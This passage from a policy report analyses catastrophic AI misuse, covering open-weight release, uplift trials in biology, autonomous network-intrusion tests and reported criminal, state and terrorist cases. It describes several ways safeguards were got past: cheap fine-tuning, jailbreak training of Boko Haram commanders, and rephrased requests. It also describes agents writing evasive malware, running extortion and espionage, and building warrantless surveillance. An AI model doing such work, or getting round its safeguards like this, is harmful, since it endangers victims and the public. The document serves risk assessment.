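The zone depends on what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning, who could use it and where, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore be acceptable later, once defences have improved. The framework has no formula for combining these factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

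It cites Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The two-week delay was far too short for most organisations to replace vulnerable systems. Testers could later remove the safeguards cheaply, so the release was safe only if an unrestricted GLM-5.3 was an acceptable risk.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) and Petropoulos and colleagues both favour common standards that would set stricter conditions for more capable models. Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but opposes prohibiting them, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. NVIDIA sells the chips that these models run on, so it has an interest in the models spreading. The letter's argument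 is still fairly strong for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, but weaker for disease, where defences take much longer to build.

Withholding one model achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar one a month later. It matters most when the model is clearly more capable than any that people can already download.

### When added cost matters

Casper and colleagues conclude that people can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough fine-tuning and data. Developers can only hope to make harmful alteration "sufficiently onerous". The difficulty required depends on who wants to alter the model and why.

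The $1,200 it cost to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards would put off most pranksters, but not a criminal group like the one that held Atlanta's computers to ransom. Even $200,000 might be a reasonable investment for people who expected to extort millions. A group like Aum Shinrikyo might also be able to afford that much, and a state could pay far more. Added cost is most likely to stop a lone person who wants to kill on a large scale but has neither the money nor the expertise to train a model on the knowledge it lacks.

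That person doesn't need to pay if somebody else publishes an altered copy, as nearly always happens with copies that have their refusals removed. But far fewer people have a reason to restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons, which wouldn't help them write violent fiction, for example. Suppose 100 people could restore it in a particular model, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so and publishing the result. The expected number of published copies would be 0.01, compared with ten in the similar example for removing refusals, and the chance of at least one would be about 1%.

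These numbers are invented, but the difference in motives is real, and it is the best reason to prefer filtering to refusal training for the most dangerous biology. The estimate could be badly wrong if useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. METR mentions a case that OpenAI's test did not cover, in which a biology start-up retrains a model extensively for its own work and then publishes the weights. The start-up would mean no harm, but others could then misuse the model without doing the retraining themselves.

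## From a compliant model to real harm

An altered model will answer any request, but its answers cause harm only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did not establish how much further a hostile user would get in carrying out an actual attack. Researchers have studied the remaining steps with simple probability models and, more recently, with experiments in which untrained people try to do the work.

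### Multiplying the steps

A risk chain is the series of steps an attacker must complete, each with its own chance of failure. In the earlier formula for serious harm, a single factor covered the person's skill and means. A risk chain splits that factor up. If an attack takes n steps and the attacker has the same chance p of completing each one, then:

P(success) = p^n

An attacker who must complete five steps, with a 30% chance of success at each, succeeds 0.24% of the time, or about once in 400 attempts. Suppose an AI system raises the chance of success at some of the steps to 90%.

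| Steps raised from 30% to 90% | Chance of completing all five |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.24% |
| One | 0.73% |
| Two | 2.2% |
| Three | 6.6% |
| Four | 20% |
| All five | 59% |

Each improved step triples the total, so the first improvement adds only half a percentage point and the last adds nearly 40. An AI system that is excellent at one step and useless at the others does little for a typical attacker, but it could enable someone who can already do the other four to succeed. The uplift therefore depends on the user as well as the system.

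Even the first tripling matters if enough people try. With 100 independent attempts, it raises the chance of at least one success from 22% to 52%.

The steps are rarely equally hard, though. If one of them has a 1% chance of success, perfect help with the other four can't raise the total above 1%. Multiplying average success rates can also badly underestimate the total, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the next. In the extreme case, 30% of attackers can do every step and the rest can do none. The average success rate at each step is still 30%, but so is the overall success rate, which is over a hundred times higher than the result of multiplying the five averages.

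### Weak and powerful attackers

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models these differences between attackers in a risk chain for biological attacks. Each actor has a level of "power", roughly their resources and skill. The chance of completing a step in the chain rises with power along an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. Actors' power follows a power law, so each doubling of power makes actors rarer by the same factor, and weak actors far outnumber strong ones.

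As a simplified example, suppose 100,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of success at every step, 10 well-funded laboratories each have a 90% chance, and all of them try.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, amateurs | Expected successes, laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 |

Removing a step gives the amateurs ten times as many successes but hardly changes the number for the laboratories. Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern across a full range of actors. When causing harm takes many steps, the culprit is probably powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As steps are removed, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on success.

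AI could shorten the chain by doing a whole step for the attacker, or it could make every step a little easier. The second effect is larger than it looks. If the amateurs' chance at each of six steps doubled from 10% to 20%, their expected successes would rise 64-fold, from 0.1 to 6.4, and overtake the laboratories' 5.3. Modest help with everything can matter more than brilliant help with one thing. (The example leaves out motive. A state laboratory that could release a disease usually has strong reasons not to.)

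Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, replies that one step is so much harder than the rest that weak actors add little to the risk. He describes Sandberg and Nelson as placing most of the danger with the many weak actors, but their model implies this only for short chains of steps. He argues that a disease capable of causing a global catastrophe would have to spread by itself and be new to the people defending against it, and he thinks its designer could not predict how it would spread.

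Montague estimates that a virus's spread depends at least 99% on its surroundings. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 25 genes, while its human hosts have about 27,000, as well as habits such as wearing masks. Nobody could have worked out from the 25 genes alone that people without symptoms would pass the virus on. A designer would have to find out by testing under realistic conditions, which laboratories are built to exclude. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He thinks even a superintelligent AI couldn't solve the problem, just as no amount of mathematical skill will give a single answer to Y = X + 7. If he is right, only a well-resourced group acting deliberately could succeed, and governments should concentrate on detecting large secret programmes instead of restricting what thousands of small laboratories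 can do.

The point about missing data is good, and it applies to any AI system that can reason but can't run the experiment. However, the multiplier is only Montague's judgement, and the argument doesn't cover known diseases, whose spread is already documented. He expects doctors to recognise a known disease and often to have vaccines or treatments for it. That would probably prevent a global catastrophe but might not prevent a very large number of deaths.

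### The able and the willing

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes between people who could build a biological weapon and people who would want to use one. Few people belong to both groups. He worries, as Amodei does, that AI could give people in the second group some of the ability to build one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses Karnofsky's scenario of an AI system helping someone make and use such a weapon to show how hard these risks are to quantify. Since nobody has seen such an attack, analysts have to imagine what it would look like before they can estimate its probability.

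The record suggests that few people have both the skill and the desire to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the publication that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history.

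AI could also help the few people who are already in both groups, such as a disgruntled postdoctoral researcher who has all but a few of the skills. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors like this than about novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the five-step example, too, help with one more step is worth most to somebody who can already do the others.

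The large trials of 2025 and 2026 recruited people with little or no training, so they are much better evidence about whether AI can make an unskilled person dangerous than about what it does for a skilled one.

### Trials on paper

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Most early trials found no advantage from having the model. In a RAND study of biological attack planning with models from the summer of 2023, 15 teams produced plans of about the same quality with and without AI. Those models are so far behind current ones that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

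In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and the researchers assigned each of them to work either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those with AI could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

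Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may overstate how well the novices did. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting all they could from the models. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

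A plan for an attack is harder to get right than an answer to a question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an unreleased model at Amazon with 527 non-experts, most of whom had a little relevant college education. Each played an attacker in a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario and wrote a plan. One group had the model from the start, one had only the internet, and one wrote a plan without the model, then used the model to revise it on a second day. Technical and security experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model.

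The researchers set a strict standard for "material uplift". On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scale, and both improvements had to be statistically significant. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biological plans showed the least uplift. Yet in all four fields, experts rated at least 19% of the instruction they sampled from the model as good as an expert's. Expert-level instruction evidently doesn't always lead to much better plans. Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters, after which it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

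AI helped much more with Zhang and colleagues' biology problems than with Gupta and colleagues' biological plans. Differences in the models and the grading may explain part of the gap, but we would expect some gap from a risk chain. Most of the problems tested one piece of knowledge or skill at a time, while a plan had to cover everything from buying materials to avoiding the police, and a mistake anywhere could make it fail. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are only experts' guesses about what would have worked.

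The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller trial of more recent models, in which novices had five hours to write a plan with either Beam, before its launch, or Kimi K3. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that neither offers novices material uplift. A comparison between two models can't support that conclusion, because both could be better than having no model. The sample was also small and included one extreme result.

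### Trials in the laboratory

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Only an experiment with real equipment can show how much the lack of it holds novices back. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a standard exercise with bacteria, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The pilot was much too small to settle the question.

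The largest such trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They used safe substitutes to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use AI models in general. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

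On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

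One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), said that the lack of a significant effect on the core tasks surprised many experts. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. Only nine people finished in total, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Even a small effect on each task may not be harmless, because a 1.4-fold gain at each of five independent steps would make overall success about five times as likely. The trial had too few finishers to show or rule out such compounding.

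In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back through the participants' notebooks and conversations for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the usual explanation for the result, that AI can't teach people to work with their hands, was only part of it. One DNA task began with choosing components and a method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right components, but many had ordered several sets and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

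So the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models had often given bad advice on the kind of problem where AI should be strongest. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. The trial's result is therefore best read as a measurement of mid-2025 models, and a repeat with current ones would probably find more uplift.

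Britain's AISI had already reached a more worrying conclusion. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI-written instructions for experiments had worked in a real laboratory, and that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix failed experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for a difficult virology task as those with only the internet. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Outsiders can't easily check internal studies, and writing workable instructions is only one step. But these findings and the reanalysis both suggest that the barrier is lower than the 2025 trial's main result implied.

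### Hacking

Breaking into a company's network also takes many steps, but nearly all of them happen in software. The attacker doesn't have to buy or grow anything, and an AI agent can carry out the whole attack itself. It can also retry a failed step within seconds, whereas a failed experiment with living cells may waste a week.

Retries make an attacker much more likely to succeed. In the chain of five steps with a 30% chance at each, ten independent tries at every step raise the chance of passing each one to 97%, and the chance of completing all five from 0.24% to 87%.

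In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The first report that a model could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network had come only in April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

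The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

Switching off the safeguards is a reasonable way to test what an altered or stolen model could do, but it means ordinary OpenAI customers couldn't simply repeat the result. Both models are closed, but if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one could match them by about the middle of 2027. The extra access is harder to judge because it spared the models some of the work, but real criminals can sometimes buy stolen logins that do the same.

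The absence of defenders probably matters most, because it meant failed tries had no consequences. In the example with ten tries per step, suppose each failure has a one in ten chance of alerting somebody who shuts the attack down. The attacker's overall chance of success drops from 87% to 33%. If half of all failures alert somebody, it drops to 2%.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved all of the company's individual network-attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% in evading detection, almost the same as the older model's 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Vigilant defenders therefore still have a real advantage. But many organisations are not vigilant, and an attacker with a 2%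 chance against each of 1,000 companies can expect to get into 20. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience.

For hacking, a capable model without safeguards is getting close to being all the skill and means a person needs. The attacker still has to get past the target's defences and turn the break-in into money or damage. Break-ins seldom kill anyone, which is the main reason the more extreme forecasts are still about disease.

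### Skill, materials and secrecy

The main objection to those forecasts is that almost nobody can carry out the physical steps, even with instructions from an AI. History gives this objection a good deal of support. Eukaryote Writes Blog summarises a book by the researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. All of them produced little of military use for the money and people they used. Much of the necessary knowledge was in the heads of particular scientists, and secrecy kept those scientists from learning from one another. Secrecy also forced managers to trust reports from their staff that they could not check. Aum's nerve gas attack failed because the group had made the poison but hadn't worked out how to spread it effectively. Transformer reports that the attack could otherwise have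 killed hundreds of people or more.

In the 2025 laboratory trial, about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks after up to 156 hours in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked. This failure rate also supports the objection, perhaps more than the comparison of the two groups does. Hong and colleagues point out that they left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked anyone to combine them into one continuous piece of work. A real attacker would have to do all of this work, without the simplifications, and keep it secret.

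In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio answer that people use "tacit knowledge" for several very different things. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and how to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, so inexperience does little to stop a novice from causing harm.

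The trial offers some evidence for each side. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which was thought to be hard to learn without a teacher. Very few people completed every task, as one would expect if the individual skills are learnable but the whole process has many steps. Eight weeks is also a short time for someone as patient as the ideological terrorist Amodei describes. AISI found that models outperform experts at working out why an experiment has failed, which is the skill that takes longest to acquire.

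An attacker may also be able to automate the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that AI systems with the right software around them have planned and run physical experiments on their own, and that such software can make a system more capable than the model alone. OpenAI has worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test how well a model proposes laboratory experiments and improves them based on the results. "Cloud laboratories" already let customers send instructions over the internet for robots to carry out. Transformer reported in early 2026 that complicated biological work still had too many steps to automate fully. That is probably still true, but such limits tend to ease over time.

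Hired services reduce the skill an attacker needs but make secrecy harder. A cloud laboratory or a contractor has records, staff and a reputation to protect. If an attacker spread the work over five companies, and each had a 20% chance of noticing something wrong, there would be a 33% chance that none of them did. An attacker could lower the risk by making each order look innocent, and an AI agent might be good at planning such disguises.

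In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect AI to have a similarly mixed effect on terrorism. They multiply the rate of attempts by the rate of success and the severity of each attack. Like Shah and colleagues, they expect AI to reduce the need for accomplices, and they think it will probably raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure that attacks will become more severe, because of the physical barriers. They don't estimate the size of any of these changes.

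Of the three barriers, hands-on skill is probably the one that AI will weaken most, since much of what looked like clumsiness in 2025 turned out to result from bad advice. But no model can supply materials, and the companies that sell them can check who is buying. In February 2026, US law still didn't require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. If the hardest step in an attack limits the attacker most, as Sandberg and Nelson found, then screening every order would hold an attacker back even if a model had made all the other steps easy.

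## What people have used AI to do so far

In publicly reported cases, people have used AI to steal, blackmail, spy and make sexual images of children, and the perpetrators of several bombings and shootings had consulted a chatbot. There is no publicly known attack in which AI helped someone kill people with a disease or cripple a country's infrastructure. Most of the detail comes from AI companies, which report what they find on their own services. The rest comes from police, courts, researchers and journalists.

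### Fraud and extortion

Criminals have mostly used AI for crimes that already existed. In an August report, Anthropic (2025) listed a bot for romance scams, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that created false identities. The company also described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped choose which data to take, analysed victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, and wrote the demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

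Anthropic's September 2026 report covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The group took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies the group was extorting.

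Extortionists carried out similar attacks before AI, but more slowly and against fewer victims at a time. One of these intrusions went from a single stolen login to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The attackers often didn't understand the systems they had broken into. They told the AI what they wanted and left it to work out where to look.

In February 2025, Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 and accused them of using ChatGPT to improve a program for breaking into accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The boys allegedly sold the phone lines they obtained, so money was at least part of the motive. Well-documented cases of teenagers using AI to hack purely for status or curiosity are harder to find, perhaps because pranks that do little damage rarely lead to an arrest or a company report.

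### Espionage and surveillance

State-linked hackers have gone furthest in letting AI run an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) discusses an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a suspected state-sponsored group. The hackers connected Claude Code, an agent meant for programming, to freely available security-testing tools. The agent searched for weaknesses, broke in, moved between machines and decided what to copy. The group got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

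Another group, which Anthropic links to the Russian hackers Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and rewrote the malware until the products no longer could. When defenders learn to recognise a piece of malware, attackers normally have to build another, and this automation removes much of that work. Western agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

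A third group targeted about fifty organisations and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group set AI agents to look for unknown flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one of these programmes found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The students' motives are unclear but probably included ambition.

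The evidence is mixed for the claim that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals, which is how CyberScoop, a trade publication, summed up Anthropic's findings. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score. But only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, which was the clearest mark of a dangerous user. Far more used it for help with earlier steps, such as writing malware or hiding it.

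The share of these accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The rating also includes potential harm, so it doesn't measure how much damage anyone did.

In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist copied about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, and built a search tool to expose people's identities.

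Some of the most serious harms may come from states watching their own people. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used the model to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks and can write an intelligence file on any phone number. The subscriber removed the step that required a warrant. A project like this would once have needed a team of engineers, some of whom might have objected or talked to a journalist.

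Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the platform kept working because it was already running on local AI models. In Iran, two units linked to the security services used Claude to build tools for identifying social media users. Claude refused their overt requests for profiles and propaganda, but did much of the programming. In *Anthropic report*, Basu (2026) adds that an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target American naval forces.

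### Sexual images

Sexual images are the main kind of misuse in which people prefer models they can run themselves. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the risks of such models, Casper (2025) explains that people who make child sexual abuse images favour these models because they work offline, where moderation is unlikely. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes this material, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

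People have also made sexual images with ordinary hosted tools. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and some children into sexualised pictures. They made the requests openly in replies to posts, and they didn't have to alter Grok to do it. Grok's maker, xAI, restricted the feature after governments in several countries objected.

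The motives include sexual gratification, bullying and blackmail, and an attacker needs neither a hatred of humanity nor any technical skill. People could fake such pictures before AI, but it took time and some ability with photo-editing software. A schoolchild can now do it to a classmate in seconds, and the harm is done once the picture circulates. Someone trying to cause a plague would still face obstacles after getting help from AI, but few of those exist here.

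### Bombings and shootings

Police and prosecutors have said that several attackers consulted a chatbot first. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article by the defence analyst Ryan Brobst, cites the Las Vegas and Canadian cases below. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 paper from an American think tank, cites the charge sheet from Delhi. The Palm Springs account is based on statements by the FBI and federal prosecutors.

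| Attack | Attacker and apparent motive | Use of a chatbot | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | A soldier who said he wanted to give Americans a "wake-up call" | Asked ChatGPT about explosives | Seven people hurt; the attacker shot himself |
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | A man who thought it wrong to bring people into existence | Asked an AI chat program about explosives | Four people hurt; the bomb killed the attacker |
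| Delhi, November 2025 | A group with alleged links to al-Qaeda | One of the accused allegedly used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make a rocket | A car bomb killed more than a dozen people |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | An 18-year-old whose motive is unclear | Described violent scenarios to ChatGPT months earlier | Eight people killed; the attacker also died |

No public information about these four cases suggests that anyone had altered the model, or shows that a chatbot gave an attacker something they couldn't have found elsewhere. In Delhi, a chatbot allegedly helped with a rocket, but the weapon that killed people was a car bomb.

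The closest known case to an omnicidal attacker is Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old who drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. Writings attributed to him expressed hope for the end of all life on Earth. He used a chatbot and was determined to die, but he killed only himself. Prosecutors said that another man with similar beliefs had shipped him chemicals for the bomb, so the chatbot had not replaced human accomplices. The case shows that someone with this motive may act on it and not just write about it. But it is a single case, and he chose a specific target that represented what he opposed.

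OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 for its violent content but decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. A provider can notice a disturbing user and still have no good way to distinguish that person from the many others who write about violence but never commit it.

In *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 who had allegedly used AI while planning to attack a school.

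These counts could rise even if AI doesn't make any attack more likely. More than a billion people use AI, and many of them ask chatbots what they used to ask a search engine, so a growing share of attackers will have relevant conversations on their phones. To show that AI contributed to an attack, investigators would have to find that the attacker learned a method, avoided a mistake or overcame a hesitation because of AI.

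### An armed group's use of AI

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, carried out 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group that has killed many thousands of people. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions used AI to help with weapons, plan attacks, avoid detection and review missions afterwards. The factions adopted AI much faster and more systematically than earlier research on jihadists had suggested.

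According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Boko Haram's members used the publicly available chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Islamic State had trained the group's commanders to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and both factions had set up AI units. Their attacks remained conventional, although some former members said the group had considered weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

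Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and 27 of them can't represent the whole group. The interviews also can't show how many more people died because of AI, since Boko Haram was making bombs and planning raids long before it had chatbots. The interviews are still better evidence of what attackers choose than a company's report, because they weren't limited to one company's customers.

An official test suggests why the group's members could manage with ordinary chatbots. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US government's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. As in the earlier trials on paper, nobody tried to carry the plans out.

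### What terrorism researchers expect

CSIS expects AI to strengthen existing trends, such as attacks by lone individuals and online propaganda, without creating a new kind of terrorism. Terrorist groups tend to be conservative about weapons because a failed experiment costs scarce money and may expose their members. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, and CSIS doubts that AI can remove these problems. It predicts that low-level attackers will become modestly more competent.

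Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* reaches a similar view based on what Islamic State and its supporters have published. Supporters began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared using AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted this as a mistake. Its advice on chatbots was amateurish. For example, it suggested asking them for ideas for a modest fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe, but makes the more likely ones only moderately more severe. They add that small gains in efficiency can build up to a large effect.

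Brobst agrees that AI-assisted terrorists will mostly use guns and explosives, but finds this more alarming than CSIS does. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. If AI gave more attackers that knowledge, conventional attacks could become much deadlier. His warning about planning is fair, but the Oklahoma City bomb also weighed thousands of pounds, and a chatbot can't supply that much material or hide the purchase.

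The Boko Haram interviews are evidence against the most optimistic version of this view, in which jihadists use AI for little besides propaganda, but they don't contradict the prediction that AI will mostly make familiar attacks somewhat more effective.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, considers how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means could happen. In a pre-mortem, people suppose that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. Stephen Casper, Juelich and their co-authors ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how it may occur.

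The falsifiable predictions improve on general warnings. If the first such attack happens in a quite different way, readers will know that the authors misjudged which mistakes mattered. But the predictions are about how an attack will occur, so their main test can't come until one does, and a long period without an attack wouldn't refute them. They also can't settle the disagreement with CSIS about how likely such an attack is.

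The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Juelich, who documented the conventional use of AI, also helped write the pre-mortem. Even if AI assisted 100 ordinary attacks for every exotic one, the exotic one could matter more. If each of those 100 attacks killed ten extra people, there would be 1,000 extra deaths. A 1% chance of one attack that killed a million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average. CSIS's evidence is about which attacks are common, so it can't rule out a rare attack on this scale, though it gives reasons to think few groups would attempt one.

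### Motives and the choice of model

Money and state interests are the most common motives in the published cases, followed by politics and sex. Mischief is probably very common but seldom serious enough to report. The violent attackers had personal, political and religious motives. Only the Palm Springs bomber seems to have wanted humanity to end, if his writings are taken at face value. These cases fit the earlier expectation that nearly all misuse would have a limited aim.

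People seem to rarely alter a model when an ordinary one will do. The best evidence comes from Boko Haram and the four attacks, where people used ordinary chatbots. They rephrased their requests, learned tricks from each other, or asked questions the chatbots didn't refuse.

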